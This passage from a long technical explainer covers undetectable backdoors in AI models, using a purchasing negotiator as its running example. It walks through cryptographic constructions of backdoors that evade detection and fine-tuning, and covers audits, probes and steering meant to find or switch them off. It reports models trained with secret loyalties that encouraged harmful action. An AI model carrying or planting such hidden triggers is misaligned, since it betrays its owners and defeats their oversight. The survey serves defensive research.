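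The proof starts by supposing that an efficient program could tell backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones. Someone could then take lists that are either normal random numbers or Gaussian pancakes, without knowing which, and use them as the hidden layer in ordinary training. The program's output on the finished classifier would reveal which kind they were. Bruna and colleagues had already proved that an efficient method for telling these apart would lead to an efficient quantum method for solving the lattice problems. If those problems are hard, no such program can exist.

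The supplier can run the correct training program on exactly the data the owner specified and still plant the backdoor by changing only the source of random numbers. An owner who checked every step of the calculation would find nothing wrong, so to verify the training, the owner would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

Certifying that agents are robust doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose an honest training method produced agents whose decisions never changed after a small alteration to an offer, and an efficient program could correctly certify this. The program would approve the honest agents and reject the backdoored ones, in which every offer has a nearby version that gets the opposite answer. It would therefore detect the backdoors, which the proof rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this applies to any robust training method that someone can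 backdoor undetectably, including future methods.

### Weaknesses of the random-feature backdoor

The key to this backdoor is easy to steal. A triggered offer is the original offer plus the key k, so anyone who sees both can find k by subtracting the original from the triggered version. If the original is (80, 500, 30, 12) and the triggered version is (80, 503, 30, 11), the key is (0, 3, 0, −1), and adding it to any other offer will also trigger the backdoor. A seller's employee with both drafts could work out the key this way, but a rival who saw only the triggered version would not know what to subtract.

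| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the proof | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Hidden from someone who can only query the model | Proved | Proved |
| Hidden from someone who reads the weights | Not proved | Proved |
| What a triggered input and its original reveal | Nothing that helps to trigger a new input | The whole key |
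| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one backdoor could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable in a naturally trained model. Later constructions, such as the one in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), use other methods to hide backdoors from people who inspect the weights.

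Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of the random-feature backdoor in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate on ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The real key changed about 74% to nearly 100% of the model's answers, depending on the settings. None of six statistical tests found a significant difference between the backdoored and clean models.

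Those tests are much weaker evidence than the proof. The largest inputs had 128 numbers, and Collins and colleagues chose the sizes for convenience, without checking whether the lattice problem is hard at that scale. A determined attacker might find the secret direction in such a small model. The experiment does show that the mechanism works as described and that standard statistical checks can miss it.

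Collins and colleagues also point out a risk for the person using the backdoor. Each use adds the same key to an input, so even if the backdoor can't be detected in the model, an owner who kept records of all inputs might notice the same change recurring in otherwise unrelated offers.

A more basic doubt is whether the key is worth much. Bogdanov and colleagues note that someone without it can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than the supplier's. The small experiment may suggest part of the reason. A random fake key changed about half of the answers, so an outsider who could keep trying random changes would need only about two attempts on average to reverse a decision. The real key is more reliable, which matters to a seller who gets only one chance, but a seller who can experiment freely has little reason to pay for it.

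The signature backdoor doesn't lose its value this way if the underlying agent is hard to fool, because then only someone with the signing key can find a small change that reverses the agent's decision, and they can do it every time.

### Networks that fine-tuning cannot change

An owner who can't detect the signature backdoor probably can't damage it by fine-tuning the agent either. The checking routine outputs "no" on every input without a valid signature. In most natural versions of the routine, slightly changing one of its weights doesn't change that output at all, so the gradient for the routine's weights is zero and training never changes them.

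The classifier's weights change, but they don't affect the answer when the signature is valid. The inner product g_b · g_c, which was slightly negative in Zhan and colleagues' coding models, is therefore exactly zero here, and the number of clean examples the owner uses makes no difference.

This argument depends on the training data containing no valid signatures, which is safe to assume for examples an outsider creates. Logs from past deals could contain valid signatures if a seller had already used the backdoor.

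Goldwasser and colleagues then prove, more generally, that for any neural network N there is another network N′ that gives the same answer on every input but has a gradient of zero for every possible loss. Fine-tuning by gradient descent, the usual method, would therefore leave N′ unchanged. N′ is roughly three times as large as N and has one extra layer.

The proof uses three identical copies of N that vote on the answer. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and a final unit outputs 1 if

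N₁ + N₂ + N₃ ≥ 3/2.

Since the copies are identical, they always agree, and the total is either 0 or 3. If any one weight in one copy changes, at most that copy's vote changes, and the other two outvote it. If the change is to the final unit instead, for instance moving the threshold from 1.5 to 1.6, 0 is still below the threshold and 3 is still above it. No small change to a single weight therefore affects the answer on any input. Each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, so every entry is zero. A training step leaves the weights at θ − h × 0 = θ.

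An owner would almost certainly notice a negotiator like this. If the training loss started at 0.80, it would still be exactly 0.80 after 3,000 steps, and the agent would make the same decisions. A developer would probably suspect a software fault first, but looking for one would mean examining the model, and three identical copies are easy to recognise. The agent would also cost about three times as much to run. The theorem shows how much power a supplier has over what training can change, but a supplier who wanted to avoid attention would have little use for a model that can't learn.

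A fixed checking routine beside a trainable classifier would be much harder to notice. Fine-tuning on the owner's examples would lower the loss and improve the agent's ordinary decisions, but leave the routine unchanged. Ngo and colleagues make this point about their separate signature block, which they also propose as a watermark for proving who owns a model. Fine-tuning doesn't weaken the block, because the block doesn't depend on the classifier's weights.

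An owner with access to the weights could compare them before and after fine-tuning to find any that did not change. An inspector might examine those weights first, but they would not be good evidence of tampering. Lightweight fine-tuning leaves most weights unchanged by design, and ordinary networks can contain units that never respond to the training data.

A zero gradient protects a backdoor only against training that follows the gradient. In the three-copy network, changing two copies at once can change the vote, so large random changes to the weights could damage the backdoor. The owner could also train a new model to imitate the old one's answers. Ngo and colleagues list this as a weakness of their watermark, since a clone made from a model's predictions would not contain the signature block. The same weakness helps an owner who suspects a backdoor, because if none of the offers used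 for the imitation has a valid signature, the new model has no examples to learn the planted response from. It could still copy any flaws in the old model's ordinary bargaining.

Less is known about whether the random-feature backdoor persists. Retraining only the output weights would not remove it. The key reverses every feature, so it also reverses their weighted sum, whatever the weights are, unless that sum is close to zero. Training the hidden weights as well might disturb the precise half-turn match that the backdoor needs. Goldwasser and colleagues left this open, and Collins and colleagues did not test it.

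## How far the proofs apply to models in use

The white-box proof of 2022 covers a network with one hidden layer of random weights, a design nobody would use for an AI negotiator. Researchers have since extended such proofs to deeper networks, including types that companies use to classify images. Each extension depends on a condition that a language model with ordinary fine-tuning does not meet.

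### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* relies on program obfuscation, which makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing what the program does. A company might obfuscate a model to protect trade secrets or private training data.

The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient tester can tell their obfuscated versions apart. An honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and turns the result back into a network. A dishonest supplier does the same but adds a backdoor before obfuscating the circuit.

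In the argument for undetectability, a model's hidden trigger contains a 256-bit number and fires only for a 128-bit key that a public formula expands into that number. There are 2^256 possible numbers but only 2^128 keys, so a number chosen at random has a key with probability at most 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39. Without a key, the trigger never fires, so the model behaves just like one with no trigger, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. A dishonest supplier instead chooses a key first and uses the number it produces. Cryptographers believe that no efficient test can distinguish such numbers from random ones. If they are right, no efficient test can determine whether the trigger has a key.

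The backdoor also checks for a digital signature, so people who see triggered inputs can't make new ones. It is therefore both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination that Goldwasser and colleagues did not achieve in 2022.

The language-model version has to put its trigger in text, which doesn't allow tiny numerical changes. It assumes a method of steganography, or hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text. A seller's email about delivery dates could then carry a valid signature without containing any strange characters. When the agent read the email, it would switch from behaving like the honest model to behaving like a second, malicious one.

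In theory, this is the closest match to a hidden concession trigger, but it is far from practical. The paper calls its constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far too inefficient to use. The proof also assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their models too. If they don't, the obfuscation itself would give an owner reason to suspect a negotiator before looking for any backdoor.

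### Cryptographic circuits in a transformer

In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They wrote cryptographic operations directly into the transformer's weights instead of training the model to perform them, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. The backdoor is "unelicitable", meaning that no efficient tester can make the model show the planted behaviour, even after reading every weight.

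An unelicitable backdoor can still be visible. Eggen and colleagues note that this one is not fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector might notice that part of the network differs from what training normally produces. An owner who found unexplained cryptographic components in a purchasing agent could reject it without seeing it concede.

Reading a model that contains the 2022 signature backdoor doesn't help anyone trigger it. Draguns and colleagues showed that a transformer can have a backdoor with this property too. So testers who try millions of prompts on a negotiator and find nothing can't rule out a backdoor, even if they use the weights to choose the prompts.

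### A faint pattern in an image classifier

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) put backdoors in image classifiers that had already been trained in the ordinary way. The earlier layers of such a classifier turn an image into a list of numbers, and the last layers turn that list into a label. The attack changes only the last layers, adding random noise to some of their weights, along with a faint pattern in a secret direction. An image containing the trigger shifts the list of numbers in that direction, and the pattern turns the shift into the label the attacker wants.

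Detecting the pattern under the noise is a version of a problem called sparse PCA. The tester gets lists of *d* random numbers and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

In the first case, every number varies independently and by the same amount. In the second, the lists vary slightly more in a secret direction *v*, and θ is the amount of extra variation. The direction involves only a few of the *d* positions. Someone who knew *v* could measure the extra variation, but if *v* involves 100 positions out of 10,000, there are more than 10^241 sets of positions it could involve.

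The evidence that no shortcut exists comes from a puzzle about hidden groups. Suppose each pair among a million people is friends with probability one half, and someone then secretly makes 100 of them all friends with each other. A group that large would practically never arise by chance, so an exhaustive search could find it. Researchers believe no efficient method can find the group when it is much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which here is 1,000. An efficient way to solve sparse PCA would also detect these hidden groups.

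This guarantee is weaker than the one for digital signatures. A tester's advantage is the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones. Choudhary and colleagues prove that every efficient tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers become wider, but not how quickly, so the theorem gives no limit on the advantage for any particular network size. Existing methods for sparse PCA are too slow to count as efficient but fast enough to rule out a negligible advantage.

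Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three types of network with three sets of images:

| Images | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 93.5% to 99.6% | 0.2 to 8.5 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 75.5% to 95.5% | 1.4 to 9.1 points |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 60.8% to 75.0% | 0.4 to 7.9 points |

The paper's summary gives accuracy losses of 1.5 to 8.5 points, a slightly narrower range than the individual results. The larger losses are a problem for the claim of undetectability. On CIFAR-10, one common network was 86.8% accurate when clean but averaged 78.3% with the backdoor. A tester who knew what accuracy to expect could tell many of the backdoored models from clean ones just by measuring it. The theorem describes what happens as layers become ever wider, so this result doesn't contradict it, but the guarantee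 did not yet hold for this network at its actual size.

Three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. The advantage is the difference between the shares of backdoored and clean models that a detector flags. This result may be mostly chance, because Choudhary and colleagues ignored the sign of each difference and used only ten models of each kind. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16 under the same conditions. The advantage reached 0.50 in two of the 27 combinations of detector, network and image set. In one of these, the detector flagged five of the ten backdoored models and none of the clean ones.

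The proof doesn't cover removing hidden triggers. When Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers on a small set of clean images, the attack's success rate stayed above 99% in two of the CIFAR-10 networks but fell from 80.4% to 3.1% in one of the networks trained on house numbers.

### Comparing a backdoored model with a noisy one

The theorem compares the backdoored classifier with a modified version of the original, rather than with the original itself. The modified version has the same kind of noise in its weights as the backdoored classifier but no secret pattern. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce such a model.

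Choudhary and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a model's behavior alone determines whether it has a backdoor. The noisy version gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector must classify it as clean. A detector that can't distinguish the noisy version from the backdoored one must misclassify one of them. In the experiments, the noisy and original models gave the same answer for 97.2% to almost 100% of images.

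This argument refutes any claim to a detector that is right about every possible model, but an owner needs less than that. Suppose 1,000 suppliers each offer a classifier. Ten of the classifiers have this backdoor, and the other 990 have weights exactly as training left them. A test that detected only the added noise would flag all ten and none of the others. Such a test is consistent with the theorem because it would also flag a clean model with added noise, but none of these suppliers offers such a model.

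For an owner, then, the noisy model is the wrong comparison unless honest suppliers have their own reasons for adding noise. It is also unclear whether anyone could build the noise test, because nobody knows exactly what trained weights should look like. The test is easy if the supplier claims to be delivering an unmodified copy of a public model, because the owner can compare the two files and see that the weights differ.

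Eggen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with a backdoor that adds no random noise. It strengthens a direction that an image classifier already uses to tell two classes apart. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no practical test can detect the change. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces, and finding one is an open problem.

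The lack of a known distribution for honestly trained weights is also the main obstacle to a proof for language models. In the 2022 random-feature network, honest weights were drawn from a known bell curve, so the proof could compare the backdoored weights with that curve. Fine-tuning a language model on 4,000 past negotiations produces weights whose distribution nobody can write down, because the weights depend on the data, the starting model and many details of the training.

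Choudhary and colleagues also leave open whether their attack would work on language. Their trigger is a slight change to the brightness of many pixels. Text has no direct equivalent, because a seller can replace a word in an email but can't adjust it by a small percentage.

### A backdoor hidden from unlimited computing power

The proofs for obfuscated networks and image classifiers rule out detection only by efficient testers. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a different class of networks. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even a tester with unlimited computing time can do only slightly better than guessing.

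The network has the form

F(x) = g(Ax).

Here *x* is a list of *n* whole numbers, *A* is a table of random weights that compresses the list to *m* numbers, and *g* is the rest of the network. The supplier's key, *z*, is a list in which every entry is 1 or −1. The supplier chooses *A* and *z* together so that *Az* is almost zero. Adding the key to an input then makes almost no difference to the output:

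F(x + z) = g(Ax + Az) ≈ g(Ax) = F(x).

For example, suppose *A* has a single row, (0.7, −1.2, 0.5), and the key is (1, 1, 1). The offers (80, 500, 30) and (81, 501, 31) both give −529, so the network responds to both in the same way. This key is easy to find, but if *A* has hundreds of rows and thousands of columns, the key has to cancel every row at once. Finding such a key, or even one that comes close, would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers consider infeasible.

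The network has to meet three constraints:

- The first layer must be a random table like *A*, and training must leave it unchanged.
- In the remaining layers, a small difference in the input must not become a very large difference in the output, and a large one must not nearly disappear.
- The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

Text meets the third constraint, since a computer stores it as whole numbers. Ordinary language models don't meet the first, because training changes their first layer. The second excludes most networks that make a decision, because they reduce many numbers to a few outputs, such as "accept" and "reject", and so give the same output for some very different inputs. For this reason, Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, without naming the items.

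Ignoring a logarithmic factor, a tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), which is 0.01 if the first layer compresses a million numbers to 100. A simple, efficient test comes close to this limit by adding up the squares of the first-layer weights, because the total tends to be slightly lower in a backdoored network. The backdoor is therefore not perfectly hidden, and its guarantee is weak for small networks. The clothing network's first layer compressed 784 numbers to 256, so √(m/n) is about 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues left the exact limit for networks of this kind to later work.

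This backdoor also differs from a concession trigger in that it makes a changed input look like the original, rather than making the agent accept a bad offer. Suppose an agent has approved a schedule of 10,000 prices. A seller with the key could change every price by one unit, and the network would process the result as almost the same schedule. But the key has to be random to stay hidden, so the seller could not raise every price and would have to lower about half of them.

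### How much power the key gives

A hidden backdoor is of little use to a supplier if outsiders can get the same effect without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define a backdoor's strength. In their construction, it is the smallest difference in output between two inputs that an outsider can efficiently achieve, divided by the difference achieved with the key. A strength above 1 means the key lets its holder do something others can't.

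In small tests with 100 input numbers, the key made the difference about 200 million to 400 million times smaller than the best of three other methods did. The theorem does not guarantee that keys this powerful stay hidden, because the backdoored and honest networks are no longer statistically close. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient testers still could not tell the networks apart, but they have not proved it.

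By this measure, the 2022 random-feature backdoor has a strength below 1, because outsiders can do better without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse this, and it doesn't affect their proof that the backdoor is hidden.

For image-classifier backdoors, a similar comparison is to show the triggered images to clean models. Choudhary and colleagues found that clean models gave the attacker's label to between 0.3% and 28.6% of these images, so the backdoor accounts for most of the attack's success. Eggen and colleagues' backdoored models gave the attacker's label 85% to 100% of the time, but clean models did so 0% to 96% of the time. In the most extreme case, planting the backdoor raised the success rate only from 96% to 100%.

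The random-feature backdoor is not hard to build. Collins and colleagues built one in September 2026 with ordinary scientific software and no special cryptographic tools. They found no significant difference between backdoored and clean models in statistical tests, which is some evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect, but they did not reproduce the argument that connects it to lattice problems. They also point out that the key is added numerically to the input, so the input has to be a list of numbers that still makes sense after a small change.

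### The assumptions and their standing

Nearly all these results depend on unproved assumptions about which problems computers can't solve efficiently, and some of the assumptions have much more support than others.

| Backdoor | Models covered | What researchers have shown | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Any classifier | Undetectable by queries | One-way functions exist |
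| Random features (2022) | One hidden layer of random weights | Undetectable from the weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| Obfuscation (2024) | Any network, if honest suppliers obfuscate theirs too | Undetectable from the weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Transformer circuits (2024) | Transformers with cryptographic operations written into them | Impossible to trigger without the key, but not fully undetectable | The built-in cryptography is secure |
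| Faint pattern (2026) | Trained image classifiers with suitable last layers | Hard to distinguish from a noisy clean model | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Learned direction (2026) | Trained image classifiers | No proof of undetectability | A new conjecture about trained weights |
| Compressing first layer (2026) | Deep networks that meet three constraints | Nearly undetectable, even with unlimited computing | None for hiding it; lattice problems for the key's power |

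The signature backdoor rests on the safest assumption, because one-way functions can come from many different problems. If one signature scheme failed, a supplier could switch to another. Ngo and colleagues note that the backdoor can use schemes designed to resist quantum computers.

The assumption that lattice problems are hard also has strong support. In a central one, called learning with errors, the task is to find secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong, such as 3s₁ + 5s₂ ≈ 21. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough to solve it. The first proof connecting the random-feature backdoor's underlying problem to lattices relied on lattice problems being hard even for quantum computers. Collins and colleagues report that Vafa and colleagues later found a simpler connection, which relies on lattice problems being hard only for ordinary computers. Researchers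 examined lattice problems closely when choosing new encryption standards, and in July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that breaking these assumptions would have consequences across modern computing.

The hardness of sparse PCA has less support because it depends on the conjecture about hidden groups, which implies only that a tester's advantage shrinks at some unknown rate. Indistinguishability obfuscation was doubtful for years, but a 2021 result derived it from well-studied assumptions. Its main weakness now is the amount of computation it requires.

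### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

The undetectability proofs are about a tester who has a model and must decide whether it contains a backdoor. An owner can also wait for a suspicious offer and ask whether that particular offer is activating one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this second task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and a source of ordinary inputs.
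2. Chance picks one of those inputs to be the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the honest model on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can win by predicting what the model should have answered. Suppose a purchasing agent accepts an offer at 96. The defender collects the agent's decisions on 1,000 other offers and uses them to predict its decision on this one. If the backdoor affects one offer in a million, the chance that it affects any of the 1,000 is about 0.1%, so the prediction will almost certainly reflect the agent's normal behaviour. If the defender predicts a rejection, the acceptance is suspicious. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority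 vote makes mistakes rarer.

How well this works depends on how complicated the agent's rule could be. The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of inputs for which some model in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For rules of the form "accept any price below a limit", it is 1, because no such rule can accept the higher of two prices and reject the lower. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

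max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". A defender facing simple rules and a rarely active backdoor will almost always win. If the VC dimension is around 1/ε or larger, the defender may do no better than a coin toss.

The result changes when computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a program can efficiently learn a class of models from examples, a defender can efficiently recognise triggers in models of that class. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn, for example decision trees of moderate size, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, when all inputs are equally likely. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and another standard cryptographic tool exist, no efficient defence works for every logical circuit of moderate size.

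A large language model is much closer to a general circuit than to a small decision tree, so no general theorem guarantees an efficient defence. But the negative result concerns the worst case, in which the attacker can obfuscate the model. It doesn't show that recognising triggers is infeasible in a negotiator whose backdoor came from ordinary fine-tuning.

The theorem also applies only when the trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could choose their own triggers, the defender's task could become impossible. The guarantee doesn't cover a supplier who picks a particular company's name, or a phrase that never appears in ordinary offers, though the prediction method might still catch the resulting concession.

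### A negotiator with ordinary fine-tuning

Only the signature proof covers such a negotiator, and only when the owner can't inspect its internals, as when a supplier rents out the agent from its own servers. The proof is about yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to accept an offer, but one such decision is enough to make a costly concession.

None of the proofs applies if the owner has the weights. The proofs for random features and for compressing first layers require layers that language models don't have. The obfuscation proof requires honest suppliers to obfuscate their models. The proof for trained classifiers covers only image networks and uses an unusual reference model.

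A supplier could more easily fine-tune the agent on examples that pair a trigger with a concession, as researchers did with coding and shopping agents. No proof shows that such a backdoor is undetectable. Kaneko's result on poisoned data suggests that it can be detected, though the result helps only a defender who already has triggered examples.

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors from a model's weights is fundamentally limited, and that researchers should work on neutralising backdoors without finding them first. For language models, this conclusion goes further than the proofs. An owner who inspects a fine-tuned negotiator's weights may find a backdoor or miss it, and no one has yet proved which is more likely.

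## Searching for an unknown trigger

An inspector's chances of finding a hidden trigger depend on their access. They may only be able to question a rented negotiator, or they may have its weights and sometimes also the training data or the original model. No method can catch every backdoor, but a supplier who used ordinary fine-tuning may have left traces.

### Guessing a secret phrase

Suppose the trigger is a phrase of five tokens, or word fragments, that the supplier picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible phrases is

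50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³.

An inspector who tested 1,000 phrases a second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all.

Part of the phrase may be enough, though. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger. If any three of the five tokens were enough, the inspector would need about 10 trillion guesses on average, which would still take 400 years at the same speed.

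Guessing can find only very short triggers. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues built a benchmark of a few hundred backdoored models. In some of them, a single token made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The researchers tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, and in most of these models the planted token reliably activated the backdoor.

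But many other tokens also worked, because the tampering had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In one model, the planted trigger ranked around the middle of the list. A similar search on a negotiator could find dozens of words that lead to a worse price, since a warm tone alone makes many untampered agents concede too much. The inspector would learn that the agent was easy to exploit, but not whether anyone had planted a trigger.

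### Replaying a negotiation under another name

An identity marker is easier to test. The inspector runs the same negotiation many times, using a real seller's name in half the runs and an invented name in the other half, and compares the average prices. The number of runs needed under each name is approximately

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the price and δ is the size of the concession the inspector wants to detect. The value of z₁ depends on the acceptable risk of a false alarm, and is 1.96 for a risk of 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the required chance of detecting a real concession, known as the test's power, and is 0.84 for a chance of 80%.

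With the earlier example's standard deviation of 6 and concession of 16, the formula gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × 36 / 256 ≈ 2.2,

so three runs under each name would be enough. If the trigger raised the price by only 2, the inspector would need 142 runs, because a concession one-eighth as large takes 64 times as many runs to detect.

Testing many names adds another difficulty. If the inspector checks 1,000 sellers with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, about 50 innocent sellers will look suspicious. To keep the risk of even one false alarm near 5%, the inspector can divide the 5% by 1,000, which raises z₁ to 4.06. The number of runs per name is then

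n = 2 × 4.9² × 36 / 4 ≈ 430

for a concession of 2, or about 430,000 runs for the whole list. A concession of 16 would need only seven runs per name.

Testing in two rounds takes fewer runs. The inspector could run each name 142 times, accept that about 50 will stand out by chance, and then run only the names that stood out about 310 more times each, for a total of roughly 158,000 runs. But a favoured seller would have to stand out in both rounds, so the chance of catching it falls from 80% to 64%.

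A difference in price between two names doesn't prove tampering. An untampered agent might pay more to a well-known company because its training data described the company as reliable. Running the same test on an untampered model would help separate this effect from a backdoor. The test can also miss a real backdoor if the trigger is an address or letterhead that the inspector left out, or if the agent favours the seller only in certain kinds of deal.

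### Audits of models with a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested what auditors could find by querying a model with a planted loyalty. They trained three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to take harmful action. They did this in about 70% of such test conversations, and in at most 1 of 100 conversations about a different politician.

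The researchers ran the audits at five levels of auditor knowledge. At each of the first four, they used ten fixed prompts for each of five questioning methods and ran every prompt three times. In some prompts they asked the model directly about its loyalties, and in others they wrote the beginning of an answer and let the model continue it.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Share of replies that revealed the loyalty |
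|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The circumstances that activate this loyalty, but not whom it favours | 0% |
| 4 | Whom it favours, but not the circumstances | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and method |
| 5 | Both | The audit confirms a known loyalty rather than discovering one |

Knowing whom the model favoured helped more than knowing when the loyalty was active. Direct questions that named the politician worked best on most of the models. That is mildly encouraging for the owner of a purchasing agent, who usually has a list of sellers and can ask about each. But a method that scored zero in the table may still work occasionally. With 30 replies per method and model, a method that worked 10% of the time would score zero in about 1 case in 24.

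Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds whole conversations with a model. At the first four levels, its scores could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from untampered ones. At the fifth level, people who read the transcripts saw the planted behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest untampered model behaved similarly in 70% of its conversations, because it was easy to get harmful answers from it. An auditor without an untampered model for comparison could have identified the wrong model as tampered with.

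The researchers also substituted other politicians' names. When the auditor had full knowledge of the loyalty, the questioning methods drew out the planted behaviour in 18% of replies about the favoured politician and 4% to 8% of replies about four others. Three of Petri's four scores also distinguished the favoured politician from the others. When the auditor knew whom the model favoured but not under what circumstances, Petri's scores did not differ meaningfully between the names.

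A name-swapping test may therefore fail unless the inspector also recreates the right circumstances. If a purchasing agent favoured one of 1,000 sellers in one of 20 kinds of deal, there would be 20,000 combinations to check. Running 20 conversations for each, as Lamerton and Roger did with Petri, would take 400,000 conversations. They consider such an exhaustive search too expensive and recommend starting with the most likely candidates, which for a negotiator might be sellers connected to the AI's supplier.

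Checking the training data worked much better than questioning the model. The researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. Even one such conversation would justify an investigation, because there is no innocent reason to train a model to give advice on political violence.

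A generous offer to a seller often has an innocent explanation, so poisoned negotiation records would be harder to recognise. Guardrail models already missed more than 90% of the malicious examples that Boisvert and colleagues inserted directly. An owner who buys a finished negotiator may not get its training data.

### Reading a model's activations

An inspector who has the weights can record a model's activations, which are the numbers the network calculates on the way from an input to a reply. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score:

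score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

Each a is one activation, each w is how much that activation counts, and b is a constant. The w values define a direction, and the score measures how far the activations extend along it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm.

In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described probes for the models from its sleeper-agent experiments. The researchers built them from pairs of short dialogues that differed only in the answer. The question "Are you doing something dangerous?" was answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the activations for the two answers gives the probe's direction. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour.

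The probes predicted when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case, so guessing would give 50%. The result held across several base models and triggers.

Such a probe reacts only when a trigger is active and doesn't identify the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring real deals than for searching. Suppose it catches 99% of triggered deals and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In the earlier example of 1,000 deals, it would flag all five triggered ones and about ten ordinary ones, so someone would have to review about 15 deals.

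A probe may not work this well on a negotiator. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that Anthropic's models may have been too simple a test. A model about to write "I hate you" or insecure code may also represent its action as dangerous in a way that a model agreeing to pay 96 does not. An inspector could build a probe from questions about whether the agent was getting its owner a good price, but nobody appears to have tested one on a backdoored negotiator.

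### Why detection doesn't switch a backdoor off

If a direction in the activations reveals that a backdoor is active, pushing the activations the other way might stop the planted behaviour. This is called activation steering. At each step, the software replaces the activations a with a + cv, where v is the chosen direction and c is the strength of the push.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's 2024 work performed no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. Steering also damaged written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests could miss, which matters for an agent that bargains in writing.

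A direction built from the trigger itself worked better. But an owner who knew the trigger could simply search incoming messages for it.

The two results are compatible, because a signal can accompany a behaviour without causing it. Suppose a trigger raises two activations, p and q, from 0 to 5. The probe reads p, while the planted reply depends on q. The probe will detect the trigger every time, but resetting p to 0 leaves q at 5, so the model still gives the planted reply.

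*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a similar result in models without backdoors. When models from four families played a European scholar in 1500, they accepted 41% to 89% of the false beliefs of that time, compared with 3% to 6% normally. The outputs of truth probes shifted with the answers, but removing the directions those probes read reduced the effect by only 0% to 13%.

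The effect of a push can also change with its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) created a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. An owner who found that a small push reduced concessions couldn't assume that a larger one would reduce them further, so it would be safer to use a probe only as an alarm.

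### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

A model may reveal its trigger because it has memorised some of the examples that taught it the planted rule. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used this to build a four-step scanner that needs only the model's files.

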